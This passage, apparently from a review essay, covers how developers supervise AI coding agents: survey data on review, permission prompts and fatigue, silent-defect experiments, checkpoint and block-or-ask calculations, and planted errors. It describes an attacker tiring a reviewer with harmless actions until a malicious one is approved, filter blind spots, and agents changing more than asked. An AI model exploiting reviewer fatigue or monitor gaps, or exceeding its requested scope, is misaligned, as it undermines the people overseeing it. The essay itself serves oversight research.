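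In the last stage of Sheridan's model, the supervisor learns. When developers update a rules file, they instead change what the agent will do next time, which may prevent a repeated mistake without making the developers better at spotting new ones. Some developers also keep notes for themselves, such as a description of what a feature should do.

The researchers explained Sheridan's model before participants drew their diagrams, which may account for part of the resemblance. Participants may also have watched their agents more closely because a researcher was watching them. The framework describes how developers supervise agents but doesn't measure how well that supervision works.

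### Where the effort goes

Developers discuss reviewing and planning much more than monitoring. Of the 1,114 excerpts that Park and colleagues collected from Reddit, 33% were about review, 21% about updating assets and 18% about planning. Monitoring and waiting accounted for about 7% each. These figures don't measure how much time each activity takes, since developers have more to say about a good review method than about an hour of waiting.

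Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how demanding they found supervision. Although 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activities most often rated this way were:

- making sense of code that wasn't their own and checking it (59%)
- keeping up with what had changed in different files, in different sessions or through different agents (58%)
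- not being sure that the result was right and nothing was missing (57%)

Human navigators can build much of this understanding as they watch and discuss the code, while supervisors often have to reconstruct it afterwards. The survey isn't representative of all developers. Wu and colleagues also discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed them suspiciously fast.

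Some developers plan carefully so they have less to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They often divided a task into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the central piece of code to show the agent what to do.

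A plan can still be too general. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write a program for that exact route, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. If the developer notices this only in the finished code, the agent has to change the code and the developer has to reread it. This may mean rereading several parts, because agents sometimes change things unrelated to the problem. Finding a mistake in the plan can therefore save more than one round of review.

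Developers on Reddit described other ways to make plans more exact. Some listed what the agent must not change, or defined "done" as a specific test passing. Others had the agent ask them about missing details. These developers believed better plans reduced later corrections, but neither Park and colleagues nor Dhanorkar and colleagues measured this.

How much autonomy an agent gets depends more on who is supervising than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities explained 2%. Most of the rest could reflect individual preferences for particular activities or errors in measurement. If a team lets each developer decide how much autonomy to give, sensitive work may get close or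 loose supervision depending on who does it.

### Watching and waiting

Developers give conflicting accounts of how closely they watch their agents. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. A year later, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the output and intervened when needed. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and at least 9% did.

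These accounts are compatible if most people check on the agent only now and then. A developer who checks every ten minutes could truthfully say that they watch the agent and intervene when needed. The web game developer, who read for a while and then left, fits this pattern. The developers in the 2025 interviews also gave their agents mostly small, quick tasks, so they had less to watch.

Most of the evidence about what people do while waiting for an agent comes from their own accounts. The developers described in the first section planned their next job, supervised other agents or watched YouTube. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One of them scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to inspect what it had built.

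Using the time to supervise a second agent is more productive than watching videos, but it may not be safer. In the flight simulation described in the first section, people missed more of an automatic system's failures when they had other tasks to do. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents during other tasks were more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand, though the correlation was weak (0.24). The survey can't show which caused which, or whether a third factor explains both.

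People who aren't watching an agent have to rely on rough signs of trouble. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they became suspicious when an agent ran unusually long or a conversation became very long. Some Reddit users had another agent look for stuck agents. These methods can reveal an agent that is making no progress, but not one that quickly builds the wrong thing.

A common problem seems to be that agents build the wrong thing. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers leave out any problems the developers didn't notice.

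### When people stop reading

Time pressure is one reason developers stop reading. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, three hours before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut back on reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Some of the same people were among the 32% who said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

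People may also be unable to judge what they read. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when an agent used an unfamiliar library, they usually had to trust it. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had known for less than a month. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Supervisors may therefore be least able to catch errors where they most need an agent's help.

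Many of the developers judged the work by the agent's plan, test results or a quick look at a summary instead of reading the code. Each of these checks can miss an error for a different reason. In the lockout example, the plan was correct, but the code locked the account one failure too late. A developer who assumed the agent had followed the plan would have approved the code.

Developers who review code carefully may still give permission prompts little attention. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, Wu and colleagues found that 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. The measure is strict, because the 61% could include someone who routinely allows internet access but examines every delete command.

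Developers who inspected diffs, which show what an edit adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. But among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The researchers still found a gap after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents.

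All these figures are self-assessments, and how a question is asked may influence the answers. Almost half of the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed described only a partial understanding of their agents' behavior, or none, while 73% of the 115 survey respondents claimed full understanding. Different people took part, but an interviewer can also ask for details, which makes it harder to claim full understanding. Similarly, 70% of the survey respondents who answered the permissions questions said they pay close attention to permissions, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

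### Checks that missed the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory experiment to compare what people believed about their checking with what they did. Thirty-six people each used an agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the provided tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests did not catch in the other two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

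Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not resolve the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one of the tasks, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers used each participant's actions to work out where the checking had failed:

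| What the participant did | Unresolved silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the provided tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most participants checked the code, but in 29 of the 43 cases they didn't test for any specific problem. Asking people to check more often would therefore not help much if they only repeat general checks.

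Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done in the first. They made additional checks equally often in both rounds, but the later checks more often revealed the defect, and participants were better at recognizing it. Practice may have contributed to the improvement as well as the feedback.

More skilled programmers also did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits the Go example, where the developer knew how to use an agent but had little basis for judging its code.

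An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so a larger study is needed to test whether people become less careful after a single success.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that participants who check more slowly find more defects. The overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Developers may be more careful with their own projects than participants were with short exercises, but they have much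 more code to read.

### Which pair behaviors survive with an agent

Joint planning is the part of pair programming that carries over best to work with agents. Developers revise plans with agents, and some ask an agent to criticize a draft or look for missing cases, as a human partner might. But human pairs can return to the plan every few minutes, while supervisors often settle it before the work starts. The agent then makes any later decisions itself unless it stops to ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

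Developers who work with agents still do some of the questioning that a navigator does in pair programming. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues asked an agent why its plan needed two classes. The students in the Copilot comparison had no easy way to ask such a question, so that comparison is out of date on this point. The laboratory results suggest that the question needs to be specific. "What is the total if the refund equals the charge?" tests a particular rule, while "Check your code" leaves the agent to decide what could be wrong.

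Human partners also question each other. A navigator who suggests a change may have to defend it, and may discover in doing so that it is wrong. An agent usually accepts a supervisor's approval without asking what the supervisor thinks the code does.

Developers still make small corrections by hand, but they now mostly decide whether to do a task themselves before it starts, rather than taking over partway through. Of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 59% said they work without an agent when that is faster or easier, and 51% when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. One Reddit user periodically rewrote a risky function by hand to keep a mental map of the code. Working by hand may preserve a developer's skills, but it doesn't prepare them to take over a different task that an agent has half finished. Bryant's navigators could take over partway through because they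 had followed the work.

Developers who supervise agents mostly lose the constant conversation of a human pair. Some read the code and talk with the model while it works, but many describe leaving it alone until it finishes. An agent keeps working whether or not its supervisor is paying attention, whereas a human partner can notice when the other person has stopped following. In the calendar session described in the third section, for example, the newcomer kept offering the keyboard to the host, who had fallen behind.

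## Role allocations for long sessions

The table compares seven role allocations, ranging from a developer watching an agent's every step to a developer responding only to alarms from an automatic filter. Evidence counts as direct if researchers measured how many errors or dangerous actions people caught while supervising an AI system. Evidence by analogy comes from studies of human pairs or simulated cockpits, or from studies that measured something other than catch rates.

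| Allocation | What the person must notice | How often the person acts | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watcher | Any error, while the agent works | Rarely | Attention drifts, or the agent outpaces the reader | By analogy |
| Approver of every action | One dangerous request among many harmless ones | Up to hundreds of times a day | The person approves without reading | Direct |
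| Approver of the plan and reviewer of the result | A wrong approach, then defects in the code | A few times per task | The person assumes the code follows the plan | Direct for finished code, only rejection rates for plans |
| Person and agent alternating as driver | Errors in the agent's turns | Constantly during their own turns | The person stops taking turns | By analogy |
| Person driving, AI as navigator | Which of the AI's comments are right | Constantly | Work is slow, and the person accepts bad advice | By analogy |
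| Two people who rotate | Whatever the role requires, plus what the last person knew | At every handover, and as the role requires | The newcomer lacks context, or each relies on the other | By analogy |
| Automatic filter, with a person handling exceptions | Whether a flagged action is really dangerous | Rarely | The filter misses something, or the person waves it through | Direct |

### Watching, approving and reviewing

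Continuous watching is the hardest of these jobs to keep up. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which people could not sustain attention efficiently for hours. Having a less reliable agent to watch would only partly help. In an experiment summarized in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

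People may be readier to step in when they do more of the work themselves. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave people a simulated air traffic control task with either more or less automation. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people with less automation resolved it faster. A developer who makes decisions throughout a session may likewise respond sooner when an agent goes wrong, but would not necessarily notice more of its errors.

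A person who approves every action stays busy, but only by repeating the same click. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands this way. Still, refusing a command can prevent damage that a later review would come too late to stop.

Someone who approves a plan and later reviews the code makes fewer decisions, and the two decisions differ. The danger lies in what the agent does between them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. They also argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that someone therefore has to assess its actions while it runs. Their position paper doesn't measure how many more errors this would catch.

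### How often to stop and check

Checking partway through a task can prevent a lot of wasted work. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, cite a study in which 81% of 48 participants preferred intermediate checkpoints to leaving all confirmation until the end. In their own survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. Because these are preferences, they show which check-ins people will tolerate but not which ones help them catch errors.

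A simple calculation shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose that a check takes c minutes and always finds a mistake, that the agent makes e mistakes per minute, and that it must redo everything it did after a mistake. If the person checks every n minutes, the checks cost c/n minutes for each minute of the agent's work. A mistake happens on average halfway between two checks, so redoing work costs about e × n/2. The total is lowest when

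n = √(2c/e)

If each check takes two minutes and the agent makes one mistake every 100 minutes, the best interval between checks is 20 minutes. If the agent improves to one mistake every 400 minutes, the best interval doubles to 40 minutes, so an agent has to become four times as reliable before it makes sense to check half as often.

The calculation favors frequent checks too much in one respect, since it assumes that the twentieth check of the day is as careful as the first. It also treats an hour of the agent's time as equal to an hour of the person's. If the agent's time is worth less, the person can let the agent waste more of it between checks. The formula doesn't apply to actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Those need a check beforehand, whatever the interval between regular checks.

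### Taking turns with the agent

If people lose track of the work because they have nothing to do, giving some of it back to them should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in three half-hour sessions of flight simulation (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996). Participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic system managed the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

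In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did. The remaining participants kept the task automated throughout. All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the task was automated again.

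This is the best evidence here for taking turns with an agent as driver. A developer could write one function or repair one test by hand every hour, preferably in the part of the program that the agent is changing. The parallel is imperfect because the participants practiced the same task they later supervised. A developer who writes code for ten minutes practices writing code, and may not get better at finding faults in the agent's code. The change of activity may also have refreshed the participants, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment, in which case any interruption might have the same effect.

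Alternation also needs a rule to enforce it. In the calendar session described in the third section, the host twice declined the keyboard when he had fallen behind, which was when he most needed to catch up. A developer working with an agent can skip a turn even more easily, since the agent will carry on. A timer would help, as would deciding in advance which parts the person will write.

People may also work better in a role they like. Valovy's doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025), reports experiments with 200 participants and interviews with 46. Assigning people to roles that suited their personality increased their intrinsic motivation (their interest in the work itself) by an average of 23% among professionals and up to 65% among undergraduates. Valovy distinguishes three modes for the AI (co-pilot, co-navigator and agent) and concludes that the choice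 between them affects people's sense of self-determination.

The result concerns the fit between a person and a role, so it doesn't show that any one role is the most motivating. It also doesn't show whether motivated people catch more mistakes. Letting people choose their roles will probably make supervisors happier, but teams should still measure what those supervisors miss.

### An AI navigator with one person or two

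The person can instead do all the driving while the AI comments. This avoids the attention problem, because the person is writing the code and the AI doesn't tire of reading it. AI models are also reasonably good at the job, judging by tests by Yang and colleagues in which the best agent found about 72% of known bugs in finished changes. But the work goes only as fast as the person can type, so most teams would reserve this arrangement for small pieces of risky code.

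Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, studied an AI in roughly this role. Twenty computer science students, each paired with someone they already knew, solved programming problems for 17 minutes at a time. The AI answered questions, commented whenever someone ran the code, and offered hints when nothing had happened for a while. Each student worked alone with the AI, with a partner and a shared AI, and with a partner while each had a private AI. Only one partner was supposed to edit the code at a time.

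| | Alone with AI | Partner and shared AI | Partner and private AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before using them (7-point scale) | 2.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Share of the code that the AI wrote | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of the AI's suggestions that students used, discussed or followed up | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| Found the AI disruptive (7-point scale) | 6.0 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

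Students working alone accepted most of what the AI suggested, though they found it disruptive. They were more selective when working with a partner. One student said they would try to understand the code before pasting it in if someone was watching the prompts.

Daryanto and colleagues conclude that a partner makes people more accountable for how they use AI. The responsibility ratings support this for pairs who shared an AI, where each student could see what the other asked. But students in pairs with private AIs felt no more responsible than those working alone, and they used as little AI-written code as the pairs with a shared AI. Feeling responsible therefore can't be the whole reason pairs used less AI-written code. Two students can also write more code between them in 17 minutes, so they may have needed the AI less.

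The percentages for AI-written code are also very uncertain. For students working alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. One pair still took 56% of its code from the AI, and the transcript shows that the partners hardly talked to each other.

The reported results don't include a count of errors caught, though one student said her partner caught mistakes she hadn't thought twice about. Using less AI code is not the same as checking it well, and developers working with a modern coding agent mostly lose the option of writing nearly everything by hand. The useful suggestion for supervisors is the shared view, since two developers who can see each other's instructions and approvals may be slower to click through them.

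A second person doesn't always help. The crews in Skitka's flight simulation did no better than people flying alone. But in *Always in (partner) action?*, a 2025 study of simulated flight, teams outperformed individuals on tasks that needed a quick response, such as monitoring the aircraft's systems. The study recommends making both people responsible for these tasks. Skitka's co-pilots had other duties and an aid to rely on, which may explain the difference. If two people supervise an agent, both should probably be responsible for catching its errors.

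### Belshee's egg timer

Two people who keep working together may come to miss the same things, an effect Wray calls pair fatigue. Rotating partners should prevent it, and the usual advice to switch every two hours comes from one software team.

*Promiscuous Pairing and Beginner's Mind* (Belshee, 2005) describes a startup team that was building networking software. The team tried swapping partners after one hour, 90 minutes, two hours, half a day, one day and three days, using an egg timer to signal the swaps. In the version that worked best, the partner who had been on a task longer had to leave it at each swap. Each person joined a task as a newcomer, stayed for a second period to teach the next newcomer, and then moved on.

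With six people on the team, productivity peaked when they swapped partners every 90 minutes. After the team grew to 11, it peaked when they swapped every two hours. Each person stayed on a task for two periods, so a two-hour rotation meant four hours on the task. When partners stayed together for a day or more, productivity was only slightly more than half its peak.

Belshee's explanation is that newcomers don't yet know what is supposed to be impossible, so they try more things. He also describes a week when the team had only three members and one went on vacation. The remaining two, its best pair, were exhausted by the end of the first day. By the third day, they spent half their time neither pairing nor programming. They recovered within a morning once the third person returned.

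The design of these trials was weak. A single team measured its own output, in units of effort it had estimated itself, with no comparison group. It ran several experiments every week, so other changes could have affected the results. People who believe in a method may also work harder while testing it. Most importantly, the trials measured productivity rather than the share of errors caught, and a pair could finish more tasks after a swap without noticing any more errors.

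In the trials, when partners swapped more often than about once an hour, the team did better by keeping one person on the task until it was finished. Belshee infers that a newcomer needed about an hour to learn enough to teach someone else. If an agent finishes most tasks within an hour, a supervisor who arrives halfway through won't have time to catch up. Changing supervisors between tasks avoids this problem. A handover in the middle makes more sense when an agent works all day on one task. The person leaving then has to explain the state of the work aloud, which may reveal gaps in their understanding.

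Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organizations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognize signs of fatigue. They base this on research into automation and attention, but did not test a rotation schedule on supervisors.

### Attention as a limited budget

Asking a person about more actions gives them more chances to stop a dangerous one, but it may also make them read each request less carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June 2026, turns this trade-off into a model. The reviewer has a probability r of judging a request correctly, which depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have already reviewed:

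r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If it is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Each request after that permanently lowers their accuracy by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20% after 65 requests.

Asking a reviewer about a quarter of an agent's actions can be safer than asking about all of them. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and four of them, spread evenly through the session, are dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 100 will be right 56% of the time on average and will stop about 2.2 of the four. If a filter passes on only 25 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is still fresh and stops all three.

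In this example, selective asking works better only if the filter finds more than 56% of the dangerous actions. If the 25 actions included only two of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop two, and asking about everything would have been slightly better.

Turan ran a simulation with 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation passed on those above a threshold to the modeled reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold:

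| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation used the equation above as its reviewer and involved no people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The three "reviewers" who disagreed about which actions were risky were AI models playing different characters. Turan calls for a study that would fit the curve to data from real people.

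The figures in the table don't show how often a real agent should ask for approval. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so even at the safest setting the agent has to ask about most actions. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, an agent with a good filter could ask about far fewer.

The assumption that reviewers start out perfect also matters. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, even early in a session. If most people are like this, a policy that keeps them fresh can't raise their catch rate above that level. Saving attention is worthwhile only if people use it when something important arrives, so the content of the requests also needs to improve.

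The model also implies that an attacker who can influence an agent could wear the reviewer out by first making the agent take many harmless actions. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, that chance began to rise only after about 100 harmless actions, so a patient attacker could still succeed.

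### Block a flagged action, or ask about it

Once a filter has flagged an action as dangerous, it can block the action outright or ask a person. The better choice depends on how good the person is and on what a wrong block costs. Consider 100,000 actions under these assumptions:

- One action in 1,000 is dangerous, so there are 100 dangerous actions.
- The filter flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Both rates come from Anthropic, though from different tests.
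- A person who is asked stops 17% of the dangerous actions, and also refuses 5% of the harmless ones.
- A wrongly blocked action costs ten minutes of work, and answering a question takes half a minute.

| | Block everything flagged | Ask about everything flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 89 | 15 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 11 | 85 |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 400 | 20 |
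| Questions to answer | 0 | 489 |

Asking lets 74 more dangerous actions run, but it saves 380 harmless actions, worth 3,800 minutes. The person spends about 245 minutes answering questions, so the net saving is about 3,555 minutes (59 hours), or 48 minutes per additional dangerous action. If the person stops only 17% of dangerous actions, asking is therefore worthwhile only if the average dangerous action does less than 48 minutes' worth of damage.

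For a person with catch rate h and dangerous actions that each cost D minutes, asking is better when 89 × (1 − h) × D is less than 3,555. That simplifies to

h > 1 − 40/D

For asking to be worthwhile, the person needs to catch at least 33% of dangerous actions if each one wastes an hour of work, 93% if it wastes ten hours, and more than 99% if it wastes 100 hours. Participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, so asking would have been worthwhile only when the damage was minor.

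If a wrongly blocked agent stalls and loses two hours of work, perhaps because it is running overnight, the required catch rate for ten-hour damage falls from 93% to 15%, and even the person who stops 17% is just good enough. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block or asks the user, so most wrong blocks would waste little time. The case for blocking is therefore stronger in Claude Code than with an agent that gives up.

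A filter can also block some kinds of dangerous action and ask the user about others. In Claude Code, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Asking makes more sense when the decision depends on something only the user knows, such as whether "clean up the PR" included permission to overwrite the history.

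Exceptions seem rare enough for a person to handle. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the filter blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. But a person who is consulted in only one session out of ten will have little idea of what the agent was doing, so any question they are asked has to include that context.

Neither choice helps with danger that the filter doesn't flag. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, the filter missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't monitor edits to files. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. Based on these figures, they should also use the filter, since a person alone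 would stop far less.

### Hedwig, an agent with adjustable autonomy

A developer could let the software adjust how often it asks for input instead of choosing one role allocation for everything. Shukla and colleagues' coding agent, Hedwig, does this by recording how the developer responds to its proposals.

Some of its rules are fixed. If the developer writes that the agent must never change files in a certain folder, a program outside the AI model enforces the rule, whatever the model decides. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much of the program it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, the score led to one of three results:

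- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead without comment.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead and appears in a summary for later inspection.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

After each decision by the developer, the program adjusts the weights of the features. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after the developer refuses three. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as the code that other programs call, without resetting the rest.

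The evaluation used two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, generated 20 decisions for each, and trained Hedwig on those decisions three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions stating the same preferences. They didn't count its ordinary permission prompts, because these don't depend on the instructions. They used another AI model to judge which operations each developer would have wanted to approve.

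| Invented developer | Check-ins wanted | Hedwig | Claude Code with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | All 4, plus 2 unnecessary | 2 of 4, none unnecessary |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 unnecessary | None |

Hedwig asked when the cautious developer would have wanted it to, but it also kept asking the permissive one unwanted questions. Shukla and colleagues prefer this mistake to asking too little, since an extra question takes seconds and a missed one can let a bad change through. Under Turan's model, though, extra questions may do more harm than that, because each one could make the next less effective.

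The evaluation used 11 operations, with one run for each condition and no human participants, so it shows little more than that the mechanism works as designed. Shukla and colleagues describe the evaluation as illustrative and plan a laboratory study.

A larger problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals, and people often approve without reading. It infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of proposals. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the average user would pass that threshold. Hedwig would then check in less often because the person had stopped paying attention. It also records refusals, test results and how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could counteract this, but the evaluation didn't test whether they do.

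The middle band also carries a risk. If the score fairly estimates the chance that the developer would approve, they would probably refuse an action that scores 0.25, but Hedwig would carry it out and mention it afterwards. That is a reasonable way to save attention when the developer can reverse the edit. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change is reversible, so fixed rules would have to cover irreversible actions.

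### Planted errors

To keep airport screeners looking for threats that almost never appear, software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to some of the images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener afterwards that the threat was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this. Airports also use the test images to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

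*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find the real ones. Students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known T to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of real Ts that people found, without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets and an eye tracker, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

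The benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, and all the planted targets were Ts, they became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that planting one letter more often made people look first at shapes that resembled it but didn't make them look at more of the display, which may explain the limited benefit.

A team could plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The planted requests would need to cover many kinds of danger, because if they all delete files, supervisors may get better at spotting deletions and still approve a command that names the live customer database. They would also need to look real, since Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that unrealistic images could make the airport system less effective.

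Planting could require too many requests. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a team would have to plant about one for every three real requests to reach 25%, which few developers would tolerate. Planting is more practical behind a filter. In the worked example above, 18% of the flagged requests were already dangerous, so one planted request for every 11 real ones would be enough.

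Planted errors also show how well each person is doing, which approval rates can't. Becker and colleagues suggest using them to detect when someone's performance drops and they need a break. Breaks worked in Mackworth's clock test, but a fixed schedule would interrupt some people too early and others too late. A team can likewise plant bugs in code for review, provided someone reliably removes them before the merge.

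Several simpler remedies have worked poorly in research on rare targets. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the problem, nor did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. A countdown on the "approve" button may therefore achieve little.

When researchers asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether the target was there, people found rare targets as reliably as common ones. But when other researchers also asked whether that item was the target, people again missed more of the rare ones. Asking a reviewer which line of a change is most likely to be wrong may therefore direct their attention to the right place without ensuring that they make the right decision about it.

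Predicting what an agent's plan will contain before reading it could also help, as suggested in the fourth section for test results. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. A developer who had already written "one count shared by all four servers" would have seen at once that the agent's lockout plan was different.
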